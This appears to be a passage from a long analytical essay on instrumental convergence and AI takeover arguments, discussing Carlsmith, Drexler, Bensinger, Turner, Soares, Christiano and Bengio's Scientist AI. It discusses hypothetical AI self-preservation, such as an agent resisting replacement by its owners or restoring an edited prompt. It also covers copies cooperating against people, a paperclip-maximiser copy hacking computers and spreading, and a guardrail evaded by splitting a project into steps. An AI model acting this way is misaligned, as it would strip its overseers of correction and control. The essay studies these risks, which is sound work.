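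An objective persists across contexts if the system has it whatever task it is doing. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that two well-known accounts of how AI might seize control assume an objective of this kind. In one, known as deceptive alignment, a system behaves well in training only as a means to a long-term goal of its own. In the other, a system comes to value reward itself and takes over to secure more of it. Both, according to the essay, rely on what it calls Consequentialist Planning, which combines two assumptions:

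- The preference assumption: by default, training produces systems with outcome preferences that stay much the same across contexts and extend beyond the current episode.
- The planning assumption: by default, training produces systems that plan to achieve the outcomes these preferences rank highly. The system represents an outcome internally and chooses actions mainly for how likely they are to bring it about.

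The essay accepts that AI systems will pursue goals flexibly. For example, a system might help a user get to a meeting next Thursday by setting reminders and choosing a sensible hour, and in another episode investigate a scientific question. It applies the same standard both times, roughly to do what the user asks in a helpful, harmless and honest way. But the outcome it plans for comes from the prompt, and the system need not have a further outcome that it wants in both episodes.

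Evidence that a system always pursues some outcome therefore does not show that it always pursues the same one. Passengers on a train all have a destination, but not necessarily the same one. The essay finds this gap in several arguments that capable systems will develop fixed goals.

One such argument is that fixed goals are simpler to learn, because a goal like "more diamonds" needs an extra clause to confine it to one week or one task. The essay replies that many goals have built-in limits, such as baking bread or winning a particular chess match. It adds that a lasting goal of the system's own would compete with earning reward on the current task, so training should tend to weaken it. This point has less force against deceptive alignment, in which the system earns reward to serve its hidden goal. The essay answers that the hidden goal would still be extra machinery, since the system could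 do well in training without it.

The essay also gives reasons to doubt that a system would come to value reward in a way that motivates a takeover. The reward signal exists only during training. To pursue it afterwards, the system would have to turn it into a preference about something in the world, such as a number stored in a particular data centre. A system that cared only about the reward in the current episode would have no obvious reason to form such a preference.

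These are good reasons not to assume that goals are fixed, but the convergence argument doesn't need them to be. Its premises can all be true of a system on a single occasion, so a goal from a prompt can make power useful for as long as the system pursues it. The system might also try to make a temporary goal permanent, because an agent that keeps a goal is more likely to achieve it. The essay replies that preserving the goal might be useful without being the best choice given everything the system values.

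One commenter describes how a single context could be enough. In this scenario, a typo in an otherwise harmless page of text turns one copy of a system into a paperclip maximiser. That copy hacks into other computers, gives many other copies the same page, and writes a new program with paperclips as its permanent goal. But the commenter agrees that deceptive alignment, as the essay describes it, needs preferences that extend beyond the episode. In reply to a different comment, the essay's author says that other risks from AI don't depend on Consequentialist Planning.

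### Keeping a company profitable for five years

Suppose a company's owners instruct an agent to keep the company profitable for five years. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. The scaffold includes the instruction in every call, so the goal can last five years even if nothing in the model's training led it to favour this company.

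If the agent plans with a good model of business, it has reason to build up cash, arrange credit and get better data. Staying in operation would also help, if the agent expects to do the job better than whoever would replace it. Its objective is temporary and came from somebody else, but five years is long enough for all of these to be useful.

After two years, the owners decide to replace the agent with a cheaper one, and the agent predicts that its replacement will lose money. If its only criterion is profit over the five years, it has a reason to prevent the replacement. But if it pursues profit because the owners want it to, their decision removes that reason. Both versions of the agent got their goal from the same prompt, and they might have behaved identically until then. Whether the agent has a reason to resist depends on whether its goal remains subordinate to the owners' wishes.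 *Two Tales of AI Takeover* has a similar example of a sprinter who wants to win but wouldn't poison the other runners, even with no risk of getting caught.

A fixed goal would make the agent more dangerous in other ways. It could manage the company well for five years to gain influence for some purpose of its own, and copies of it in other companies could work towards the same end. If the goals came only from prompts, a copy running a competitor would instead be trying to take the first company's customers. A commenter on the essay suggests that copies with different goals might still cooperate, if each would rather have another copy in control than people.

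The agent's memory could also let new goals persist. Another commenter recommends giving models short tasks with a checkable result, such as producing a structural plan for a building in an hour. The commenter also recommends not passing on a record of the models' earlier thinking, which might contain goals they had set themselves. Both are difficult in a five-year job. Suppose the agent writes a note in its first year saying that the company must never depend on a single bank. In later calls, the agent might treat the note as part of the instruction, even if the owners would have been happy with one bank.

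### Whether narrow planners stay narrow

If the argument applies most clearly to planners with broad models and long horizons, developers could try to build only narrow ones. The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known case that narrow systems could be enough, even for very advanced AI. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler described AI systems as performing services, things somebody wants done "in bounded time with bounded resources". *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) develops this into a model in which many such services together could do everything people want from advanced AI. One service would be to develop new services, so the whole could keep acquiring abilities without any single agent having them all.

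Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, then a superintelligent system can have a goal with tight limits on time and resources, and acquiring more resources may not help with such a goal. A translation system might know a lot about the world because this helps it translate, but its task ends when the text is translated. Drexler also argues that stronger optimisation can make a system safer. If developers train a system to do a bounded task as quickly and with as few resources as possible, computing time spent on anything else makes it worse at the task.

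Drexler still expects some services to pursue the familiar instrumental goals on purpose, as a security service does when it protects a computer network. Others might show what he calls tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light without planning to. For example, if companies keep and copy the services that are hardest to do without, those services will spread without planning to survive.

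In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo called the ideas in Drexler's model important but was sceptical of many of its conclusions. One difficulty for any plan to keep systems narrow is that an objective that is small in training may grow in use. Some people devote their lives to preventing disasters centuries away, though evolution never rewarded anyone for caring about events so distant. They extend ideas such as safety and fairness from small cases to large ones, and a trained system could do something similar. But this isn't inevitable. Humans spread over the whole planet mostly by pursuing small, local aims, so very large effects don't show that anyone had a large-scale goal.

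Carlsmith agrees with Drexler that many tasks, such as translating languages and classifying proteins, don't seem to need planning with a broad view of the world. He also sees benefits in specialisation. For example, a phone's camera and torch are worse than the best separate ones. But he gives three reasons to expect developers to build broader planners.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the usefulness of planning. Planning is useful for tasks like creating a profitable product or running a scientific experiment, which require bringing about a particular result in a complicated and unfamiliar setting, often with few chances to learn by trial and error. Narrow systems could share the work, with people checking some of the steps, but as the systems got faster, there would be pressure to remove the people who slowed them down. A company that often redesigned its factory would also prefer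 adaptable robots over ones it had to replace. Carlsmith says he would be substantially comforted if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

His second reason is that, with the available techniques, building a planner may be the cheapest way to automate a task even if the task doesn't require one. Carlsmith compares this to a world where flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, so manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables even though no customer asked for them. There is little training data for a job like running a railway system or a company, so developers might do best to train a general agent that learns new tasks quickly and then specialise it. Carlsmith credits Ngo with this suggestion.

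Planning might emerge as a by-product of a system becoming more sophisticated. Training a system to do something that doesn't look like acting in the world, such as predicting text, might produce internal planning that its designers neither intended nor noticed. A system might also infer strategically important facts from information that seems harmless.

Language models don't fully match either side's expectations. Developers train one general model and then give it bounded tasks, such as translating a letter or correcting a program. The model may stay within each task, as Drexler hoped, but the limits come from its prompt, training and scaffold rather than from a lack of knowledge. A user can switch the same model from translating letters to managing a company by writing a different prompt.

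Specialisation also gives limited protection if the speciality is itself a form of power. Carlsmith's example is a system that is very good at hacking into computers and copying itself. It could spread widely without being good at anything else.

A further argument is that planners have a reason to become better planners. In *P₂B* (2021), short for "Plan to P₂B Better", the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar propose that all the familiar convergent goals are instances of one maxim: "make there be more and/or better planning towards your goal". An agent can follow it in three ways:

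- It can improve the planning of those who share its goal, starting with itself, by getting better data or faster algorithms.
- It can give them better options, for instance by acquiring resources.
- It can increase their number, by staying in operation, keeping its present goals, recruiting allies or building successors.

Even looking up from a phone while walking through a building counts, because a moment later the walker knows better where the door handle is. Kokotajlo and Kumar argue that this makes planning self-correcting, because a planner with a poor model or too few options can often recognise the problem and work on it.

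They concede that the claim may be close to true by definition, since they use "planner" and "better" very broadly. They count bags of heuristics as planning if the results are similar to those of working out the consequences. One commenter objects that an optimal policy could be stored as a table, which can't plan any better but may still seek power. Another doubts that better planning is more fundamental than resources, because one could equally say that better planning is for making use of resources.

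The maxim also doesn't make every planner broader. Better planning would help AlphaZero win, but it can't plan to get more hardware because its model contains only the board. An agent with ten minutes left will improve its planning only if the improvement helps within those ten minutes. The theorem-proving system, by contrast, knows about computers and could use more of them to search for its proof. The company's agent also knows about computers and has five years, so renting more computing power in the first month could be an ordinary business decision.

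## Producing a plan and acting on one

A system can write an excellent plan without planning anything. Carlsmith's definition excludes a language model that merely imitates a consultant's advice on opening a bakery, and premise 1 is false of such a model because it doesn't choose its words for their predicted consequences. But someone may still carry out the plan, and some writers think the danger comes from carrying it out, whoever wrote it. The software around the model may also execute the plan automatically, which makes it less clear which system the argument should be applied to.

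### The case that the plans are the danger

Zack Davis called instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology" in a group discussion that Turner quotes in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Rob Bensinger had given a fuller version of the argument in 2023, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Bensinger defines a plan as a sequence of actions, which can include writing text, that pushes the world towards some state that is very hard to reach.

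Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with odds that depend on its length. We know only that it would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as inventing software that runs a fast simulation of a whole human brain. Carrying out this plan, he argues, would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

- A task this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that would also make many other dangerous things possible.
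- A plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps to control as many resources as possible and remove potential threats.
- People's bodies, food, water and air are resources, and people are also a potential threat, since they could build a rival AI with a different plan.

None of these reasons depends on who wrote the plan. A person who carried it out in good faith would do as much harm as an AI with goals of its own, so if the argument works, it works without premise 1.

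The second reason depends on looking only at plans that succeed. Suppose that half of 400 candidate plans include seizing resources, and that this step raises a plan's chance of success from 1% to 4%. Then eight of the 200 plans with the step succeed, and two of the 200 without it. Seizing resources is therefore part of half the candidate plans but eight of the ten successful ones.

Bensinger argues that current machine learning is on track to produce systems closer to a random draw than to a civilisation of brilliant humans. He doesn't think that AI systems literally draw plans at random, and he concedes in a footnote that neither comparison is a particularly good approximation of machine-learning systems. He says people are used to trusting plans because the plans they encounter are weak or come from human brains, which are much alike. He adds that a system trained to imitate people need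 not work like a person, just as a system can model clouds well without being a cloud.

### Turner's reply

Turner distinguishes instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals, from what he calls success-conditioned convergence, the claim that most plans that achieve a given hard goal involve the AI behaving dangerously.

Either claim could be true without the other. Nearly every goal gives people a reason to file a tax return, but filing one is harmless. Conversely, most ways of inventing brain emulation might be dangerous even if few other goals called for anything similar. Bensinger's thought experiment is about success-conditioned convergence, since it concerns plans for a single goal.

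Turner then argues that both claims need an assumption about what he calls AI psychology, meaning anything that affects how an AI computes its next action. He imagines standing in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to bananas and the other to apples. He has only a few minutes, so he can't eat both, regardless of his psychology. But which door he takes, if any, depends on what he wants and how he thinks.

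The same goes for an AI and its plans. Let Plans be the set of possible plans, and let f be whatever process takes this set and returns one plan. According to Turner, people who locate the danger in the task itself are tacitly assuming a particular process:

f(Plans) = the plan with the highest probability of success

If safe plans are rare or less likely to succeed, this process may well return a dangerous plan. With a safety constraint that correctly identifies every dangerous plan, the process never returns one, but its best plan may have a lower chance of success. Turner calls the difference the alignment tax. If the best plan of any kind has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has a 70% chance, the tax is 20 percentage points. The size of the tax depends on the world, but whether the AI accepts the lower chance of success depends on how it selects plans.

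If a task has no safe plan, as with torturing everyone forever, the danger comes from pursuing the task at all. Neither Davis nor Bensinger claims that brain emulation is like this. If safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes entirely from how the AI selects its plan. Most real tasks fall between these extremes, and the danger depends on both the task and how the AI selects its plan.

Turner makes the same point about instrumental convergence. Even his own theorems about power-seeking assume something about how a system gets from a goal to a choice. In response to the objection that companies will deploy AI systems that pursue only success, because such systems are more profitable, he says that this is an argument about economic competition and still relies on a claim about how the systems trade off safety against success.

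### Ten successful plans

Take the ten successful plans from the earlier example, eight of which are harmful. Suppose that they are 3 to 12 pages long, with one plan of each length. The chance of ending up with a harmful plan depends on the selection rule and, for some rules, on whether the two safe plans are the shortest or the longest:

| Selection rule | Risk of harm if the safe plans are the shortest | Risk of harm if the safe plans are the longest |
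|---|---|---|
| Draw a plan with equal odds | 80% | 80% |
| Draw a plan, with each extra page halving its odds | 25% | 99.7% |
| Take the shortest plan | 0% | 100% |
| Reject harmful plans, then take any other | 0% | 0% |

Every row uses the same ten plans. If eight out of ten successful plans are harmful, the risk is 80% only if each plan is equally likely to be drawn, and in Bensinger's version the chance of drawing a plan depends on its length. Safe plans might be longer because they need extra steps to obtain consent and test for side effects, or shorter because they leave out the fight for control.

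The filter can leave the system without a usable plan, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the system has time to examine only three of the ten plans, chosen at random. The chance that all three are harmful is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%, and a system with the filter would then have to give up. A system without the filter would always find a plan that works, so the alignment tax here is about 47 percentage points.

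Real filters also make mistakes, so the proportion of harmful plans among those proposed matters a great deal. If this filter misses a quarter of harmful plans, it will on average accept two harmful plans along with the two safe ones, so about half of what it accepts will be harmful. If only two of the original ten plans had been harmful, the same filter would accept, on average, half a harmful plan along with the eight safe ones, so about 6% of what it accepted would be harmful.

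### What is left of the claim

Turner allows that a weaker version of the original claim may hold, namely that training hard for success will by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are unsafe. This version explicitly assumes something about how AI systems select plans, which evidence about training could support or count against. People also disagree about how to describe what training selects. In the discussion under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a commenter objects to describing it as a random draw from all networks that do well in training, because training favours simple ones.

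One commenter on Turner's post thinks that he dismisses the original claim too quickly. The commenter's analogy is two equal containers of gas connected by an open sliding door. Anyone who closes the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. This is a good explanation even though someone could, in principle, build a device that tracked the particles and opened the door only for those moving in one direction. The rarity of safe plans might similarly be a good first explanation of why a particular AI would do harm. Turner replied that it is still wrong to locate the problem in the space of programs rather than in how we draw from it. The commenter answered that the discussion had not settled whether AI resembles the gas.

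The analogy seems to depend on whether the selection process responds to harm. The gas explanation works because people who close doors don't respond to where the particles are. Developers, however, train against harmful plans and refuse to carry them out when they can recognise the harm, so the analogy is poor for plans they understand. The analogy is better when the plan is to invent brain emulation, because that plan might include steps that no reviewer could assess.

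Turner's reply doesn't show that the argument needs premise 1. His definition of AI psychology is so broad that it includes rules that predict nothing, such as taking the shortest plan. Another commenter similarly said that Turner's notion concerns which policies are likely, not how a system makes decisions.

But Bensinger's thought experiment stipulates that the plan succeeds, so it assumes that something has already picked out the plans that would work. A process that wrote text at random would almost never produce a working plan for brain emulation. To find one, somebody would have to predict what each plan would lead to, try the plans out, or train a system on the results of earlier attempts. For a task that nobody has ever done, this seems hard to do without a lot of prediction, so there is probably a planner somewhere in the process, even if it isn't the system that writes the plan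 down.

### Where the system ends

Suppose a village wants to raise £5,000 for a new roof on its hall, and someone stores this goal in a file. A scaffold then repeats the following steps:

1. It sends the goal and a record of what has happened so far to a language model and asks for five possible next steps.
2. It asks the model, in a separate call, what would probably follow from each step.
3. It asks the model to score each predicted result against the goal.
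4. It carries out the step with the highest score, for example by sending an email or booking a room.
5. It adds the result to the record and starts again.

This works even if the model has no aims of its own. In each call, it might only be producing a likely continuation of the text. The scaffold is a few dozen lines of code and contains nothing about fundraising. But the combination predicts the results of possible actions, compares them and acts on the comparison, so premise 1 is true of it. This is a simple case of Carlsmith's point that a planner can consist of parts that don't plan.

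Bengio and colleagues similarly say that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not directed at any goal, though later training usually makes it somewhat goal-directed. Even without that training, a scaffold can use the model in a goal-directed way by including a goal in the prompt before every action.

Not every scaffold turns a model into a planner. If we remove steps 2 and 3, the scaffold carries out the model's first suggestion. The model might suggest a cake sale because fundraisers usually begin with one, and the loop would not compare that idea with any alternative. Whether this simpler loop plans depends on whether the model makes such a comparison internally, which is hard to tell from its output.

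The boundary also matters for the other premises, because the argument works only if all of them are true of the same system. The model may contain a great deal of knowledge about renting servers and moving money, but premise 2 is true only if the loop uses that knowledge when it compares actions. If the scaffold lets the model choose only from a list of six kinds of village event, the loop will compare only those. If the scaffold accepts any suggestion, much more of the model's knowledge can affect what the loop does. Premise 4 also depends on the model's scores. If the model gives fraud a score of zero, that will restrain the loop, even though the file contains nothing about fraud.

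Someone could also swap in another company's model halfway through, and the loop would keep raising money for the roof. Any power the loop acquired would therefore serve the goal in the file, whichever model it was using. Testing the model by itself and finding no lasting aims would not show that the loop has none.

A person can also do what the scaffold does. If the hall's treasurer asks a chatbot each morning what to do next and always does it, the arrangement may work much like the automated loop. But the treasurer is doing the planning if they ask for several options and think about where each would lead. An older debate about AI safety focused on this kind of arrangement.

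### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the institute (later renamed MIRI) had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

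According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent can both begin by calculating the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given the available data. The agent then carries out A, while the tool explains the calculation to the user, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions would score well. He thought such a tool could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. He also thought it should be "our default picture" of how very advanced AI would work, since practically all existing software could run this way.

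Karnofsky's tool searches through actions and predicts their results, but these are actions for the user to take. It doesn't choose what to put on the screen by predicting how the user will react. Premise 1 is therefore false of it, but only as long as the tool's explanations have no purpose beyond reporting the calculation.

Much of the protection would come from the user, who can reject harmful plans. *Tools versus agents* describes asking an AI to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. A user would easily see which to reject, but might miss the danger if the plans were for a new industry and each ran to a thousand pages.

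Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied later that year. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* summarises two of his main points, that tool AI is not simple to build and that it isn't obviously how advanced AI should or will be developed. He saw the difficulty in the step that explains the plan. The full reasoning behind a chess program's move is a tree of billions of positions, so the program has to select what to show the user. If it selects the explanation that will give the user the most accurate beliefs, it is already modelling the user and choosing its output for its effects on them. On the second point, he noted that plenty of software acts without asking anyone, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mixture.

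The writer Gwern went further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that competition would push people from tools to agents. One reason is speed. If a human supervisor takes up half the time spent on each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of the whole process. Human checks may also become less useful as the software improves. When people first competed at chess with the help of programs, the humans chose most of the moves. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

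Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools at answering questions. A system learns faster if it can decide which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem, and all of these are actions. An agent can always choose to only communicate, so with enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful, it should do at least as well as a tool.

This seems right about what an agent could achieve, but it covers very different kinds of action. A network that decides which part of an image to examine more closely acts only on its own computation. Even if it decides by predicting the results, its predictions don't cover money or shutdown, so premise 2 is false of it. A system that decides which laboratory experiments to pay for is much closer to the agent the convergence argument describes. Gwern's point about learning gives developers a reason to build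 both kinds of system, but they could get many of the gains from the first kind without building the second.

Karnofsky later became more concerned about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled guessing that experts had strong reasons for not worrying, and that the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of them. As he got to know the field, he changed his view and concluded that no established discipline had the relevant expertise, which is different from finding that the distinction was mistaken.

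One part of his forecast has held up badly. By 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents. But he had also said that software can often run in either mode, and this fits language models well. The same model can suggest a route to a person or, with a scaffold, book the tickets.

### A scientist without goals

Bengio and colleagues want to revive the non-agentic option with a proposed system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. It has two parts. A world model generates theories about what caused the available observations and assigns each theory a probability. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and uses the theories to estimate the probability of Y given X.

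In the Scientist AI proposal, agency rests on three "pillars": intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. Scientist AI is supposed to have a great deal of intelligence, very little ability to act and no goal-directedness. The main safeguard is that each question has only one correct probability, given the world model, which leaves the system no room to choose an answer for its effects. If a patient's symptoms make an infection 30% likely, the system should output 30%, whether or not this leads the doctor to prescribe antibiotics.

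A training objective can undermine this neutrality. Bengio and colleagues contrast an ordinary classifier, which learns to assign accurate probabilities to categories, with one whose designers doubled the weight of one category. They count the second as having a preference. They also worry about predictions that make themselves true, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote. To prevent this, the system can answer as if it didn't exist or its answers had no effect on the world.

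Unlike the narrow systems that Drexler favours, Scientist AI could have a world model that covers money, computers and its own off switch, and it could predict accurately what a power-seeking agent would do. Premise 1 would still be false of the ideal design, because nothing would select its answers for their consequences. A real network would only approximate the correct probabilities, though Bengio and colleagues expect the errors to shrink as developers use more computing power.

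They also answer Gwern's claim that a system needs to act to learn well. People can use the probabilities to help work out which experiment would be most informative, so scientific discovery wouldn't require a system trained by reinforcement learning.

The main objection is that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by putting it in a loop. A scaffold could list actions and query Scientist AI for the probability that each would achieve some goal. If the answers were 20%, 35% and 60%, the scaffold would carry out the third action, feed back the result and query it again. Every answer could be honest and free of preference, but the loop would be a planner, and better predictions would make it more capable. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could do this deliberately or by accident.

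They propose to remedy this by using another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that answering a question would cause harm, and the system would withhold the answer if this probability exceeded a set threshold. They say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, and that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international treaties.

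A guardrail of this kind could stop many obviously dangerous requests, but it could miss the danger in a project that a loop divides into small steps. Suppose the threshold is 5% and a project takes twenty steps, each with an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm. Every step would pass, but the whole project would have about an 18% chance of causing serious harm. To assess that risk, the guardrail would have to link twenty separate questions to the same plan. Someone with a copy of the system could also remove the guardrail.

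## Defining goal pursuit by behaviour alone

A language model and a scaffold can together form a planner even if neither plans alone, so it isn't always clear where in a system to look for planning. Some writers think there is no need to look. Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, writes in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about what happens inside the system.

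He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But suppose it spat out the oranges we put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. We might then start talking about its goals, even if we had no idea how it worked.

If wanting in this sense is enough for the convergence argument, premise 1 is unnecessary, because the argument applies whether or not the system selects actions for their predicted consequences. Carlsmith gives a similar version of the argument that does not assume planning. Both use the obstacles a system has already overcome to predict how it will respond to one it has never encountered, such as a person trying to switch it off.

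### Long tasks and wanting

Soares was answering people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. He pointed out that the models of 2023 were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. He considered these two observations "more-or-less the same fact", for the following reasons:

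1. To complete a long task, a system has to steer a large and only partly visible world into a particular state that is hard to reach.
2. Things will go wrong along the way that nobody foresaw.
3. A system that drifted towards a new target whenever something went wrong would rarely reach the old one.
4. So a system that succeeds reliably must keep returning to the same target, which is what wanting means on this definition.

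In an earlier comment, Soares argued against trying to avoid this by having the system write out a complete plan in advance, because the plan would be far too big. A plan for twenty biology experiments in a row, each with ten possible results, could need 10²⁰ branches, while a researcher who waits for each result has to think about only twenty results.

Soares adds that a system's wants may differ from what its developers trained it to do. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they later invented birth control. He also expects a system that is very good at removing obstacles to treat people who try to shut it down as obstacles.

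Step 4 almost follows from the definition, as Soares admits, but the prediction about shutdown does not. The agent with the five-year goal might get past a thousand obstacles because it wants the company to make a profit, or because it wants what the owners want. These two goals lead to different behaviour only when the owners decide to replace the agent, so we can't infer from the thousand solved problems which one it had.

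In a review below Soares's post, Steven Byrnes agrees that the same fact, that AI doesn't pursue long-term goals by itself, relieves some people and disappoints investors. But he sees at least three ways people might avoid a disaster from systems that do pursue such goals. A system could want to act with integrity more than it wants to achieve those goals. Its wanting could work in a way that doesn't extend to turning on its developers. Or people could decline to build such systems and keep humans involved in the decisions.

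### Christiano's objection and Kokotajlo's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that a system can be an adequate tool for long tasks without wanting anything in the sense that arguments about AI risk require. Suppose a system is good at saying which action would do most to bring about X. To test whether it wants X, Christiano would ask it which action would do most to bring about Y. If it answers equally well, it may just be good at predicting the effects of actions.

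Someone could give this system an email account and keep asking it about X. The combination would then find ways around obstacles to X, so on Soares's definition it would want X. But the user could change what it wanted by typing a different question. Christiano thought Soares's argument switched between two meanings of "want". By definition, a system that completes a long task wanted to complete it, but that doesn't imply it has the kind of want that would lead it to undermine tests and safety measures.

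Christiano expected more capable systems to be more likely to want things. A system that gets high reward in many different contexts might come to want reward, or something that usually accompanied reward in training. He tied this to general competence rather than to long tasks in particular, and he thought each new language model provided evidence about it.

Another commenter described how a system might do long-term work with only short-term aims. A human reviewer looks at each hour of the system's actions and rates how good they seem for an objective six months away. The system might learn to aim for a good rating for the current hour, or something close to that, and still get six months of work done. The commenter conceded that this could be much less efficient than training on the final result.

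Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the two researchers behind the maxim "Plan to P₂B Better", replied that a want people can see and control is still a want. He agreed that an AI that wanted only what its prompt specified would be very safe, but Soares's title doesn't mention "hidden uncontrollable wanting". He also agreed that arguments for AI risk depend on people's inability to notice and control what an AI wants, but he didn't think this inability belonged in the definition of wanting. He thought language models with the right prompt and scaffold already wanted things, though less than people do.

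Soares and Christiano agree on most of the facts. Their disagreement is clearer if we distinguish two ways of interfering with a system. Someone can put an obstacle in its way, for example by deleting a file that an agent needs, or change its goal by editing its prompt. Soares's definition requires a system to persist when there are obstacles, but it leaves open whether a new instruction counts as one. An agent that accepts the edit and starts on the new goal is a tool in Christiano's sense, while an agent that restores the old prompt has the kind of want that worries everyone in the discussion.

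Kokotajlo's point still matters for the convergence argument, which can apply to a goal given in a prompt. An agent may rent a thousand servers to pursue its current goal even if it would accept a new prompt an hour later. But Christiano seems right that the prediction about shutdown needs a further premise about how the system treats changes to its instructions.

### Four attempts at precision

It is hard to define any of this exactly. *Defining optimization*, a page by a research group that counts the definition among its core problems, reports that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". The four well-known attempts at a definition all rely on what a system does, or would do, not on how it works inside.

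The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what an object will do. We assume that the object is rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. According to Dennett, we are justified in attributing goals to something to the extent that this helps us predict it. Carlsmith's "close enough" standard for planners is similar, but he is more interested in the process behind the behaviour.

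Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from any point in a broad set of configurations, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target configurations. The system must keep doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The definition doesn't separate an agent from its surroundings.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. With Flint's settings, a guess of 1 becomes 1.004, and the guesses keep rising towards 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses fall back towards 1.414. Most software would give a wrong answer or crash after a change like that. But −1 is outside the basin of attraction around 1.414, so overwriting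 the guess with −1 would send the program to −1.414.

Flint also calls a system retargetable if a tiny physical change would give it a different target. A robot that carries a vase to a particular spot is retargetable, because changing a few memory cells would make it take the vase somewhere else, but a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not.

One reviewer of Flint's essay objects that it leaves out learning. An agent can steer the world towards an outcome without knowing in advance what kind of world it is in. The reviewer argues that if we ignore this, we would have to class pandemics and runaway global warming with the risks from AI, although they need very different solutions.

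*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse on an icy floor with a square on either side of it. The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that learns about the change will start choosing left. It would also switch to left if the cheese stayed mostly on the right but the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped to the other side.

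A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this example to criticise definitions based only on what a system actually does. Their own definition depends on what the system would do if its actions had other effects, much as the devaluation test depends on what a rat does once it no longer wants the pellets.

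**MacDermott and colleagues.** The other three accounts don't put a number on goal pursuit. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. They choose a utility function U, and for every level of success that a policy could have at U, they find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies are their model of how something pursuing U would behave, from hopeless to perfect. They then pick the one that best predicts the system's real decisions and compare it with blind guessing:

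score = average of [log(probability that the best model gave the decision) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of options. For a series of decisions, we add the terms for each one. Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives this move a probability of 80%, so the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Blind guessing between two options gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

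A hundred such choices could raise the score to 69, so longer tasks can provide more evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. Harder targets can too. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies on a small grid with a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square but only 16.8 when any of three squares counted, because a policy could more easily succeed by accident. This fits Soares's intuition that success at long, difficult tasks is a sign of wanting.

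### A thermostat, a fire, a bottle cap and a chess table

None of the following four things satisfies premise 1, so if a definition counts any of them as pursuing a goal, meeting that definition isn't enough to establish the premise.

A household thermostat fits most of the definitions. The room returns to twenty degrees from many starting temperatures and after someone opens a window, so the room, heater and thermostat together are an optimising system in Flint's sense. The system is also retargetable, because turning the dial changes the target temperature. If the thermostat always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, it gets the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for the goal of keeping the room comfortable.

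Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone altered the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about such heaters.

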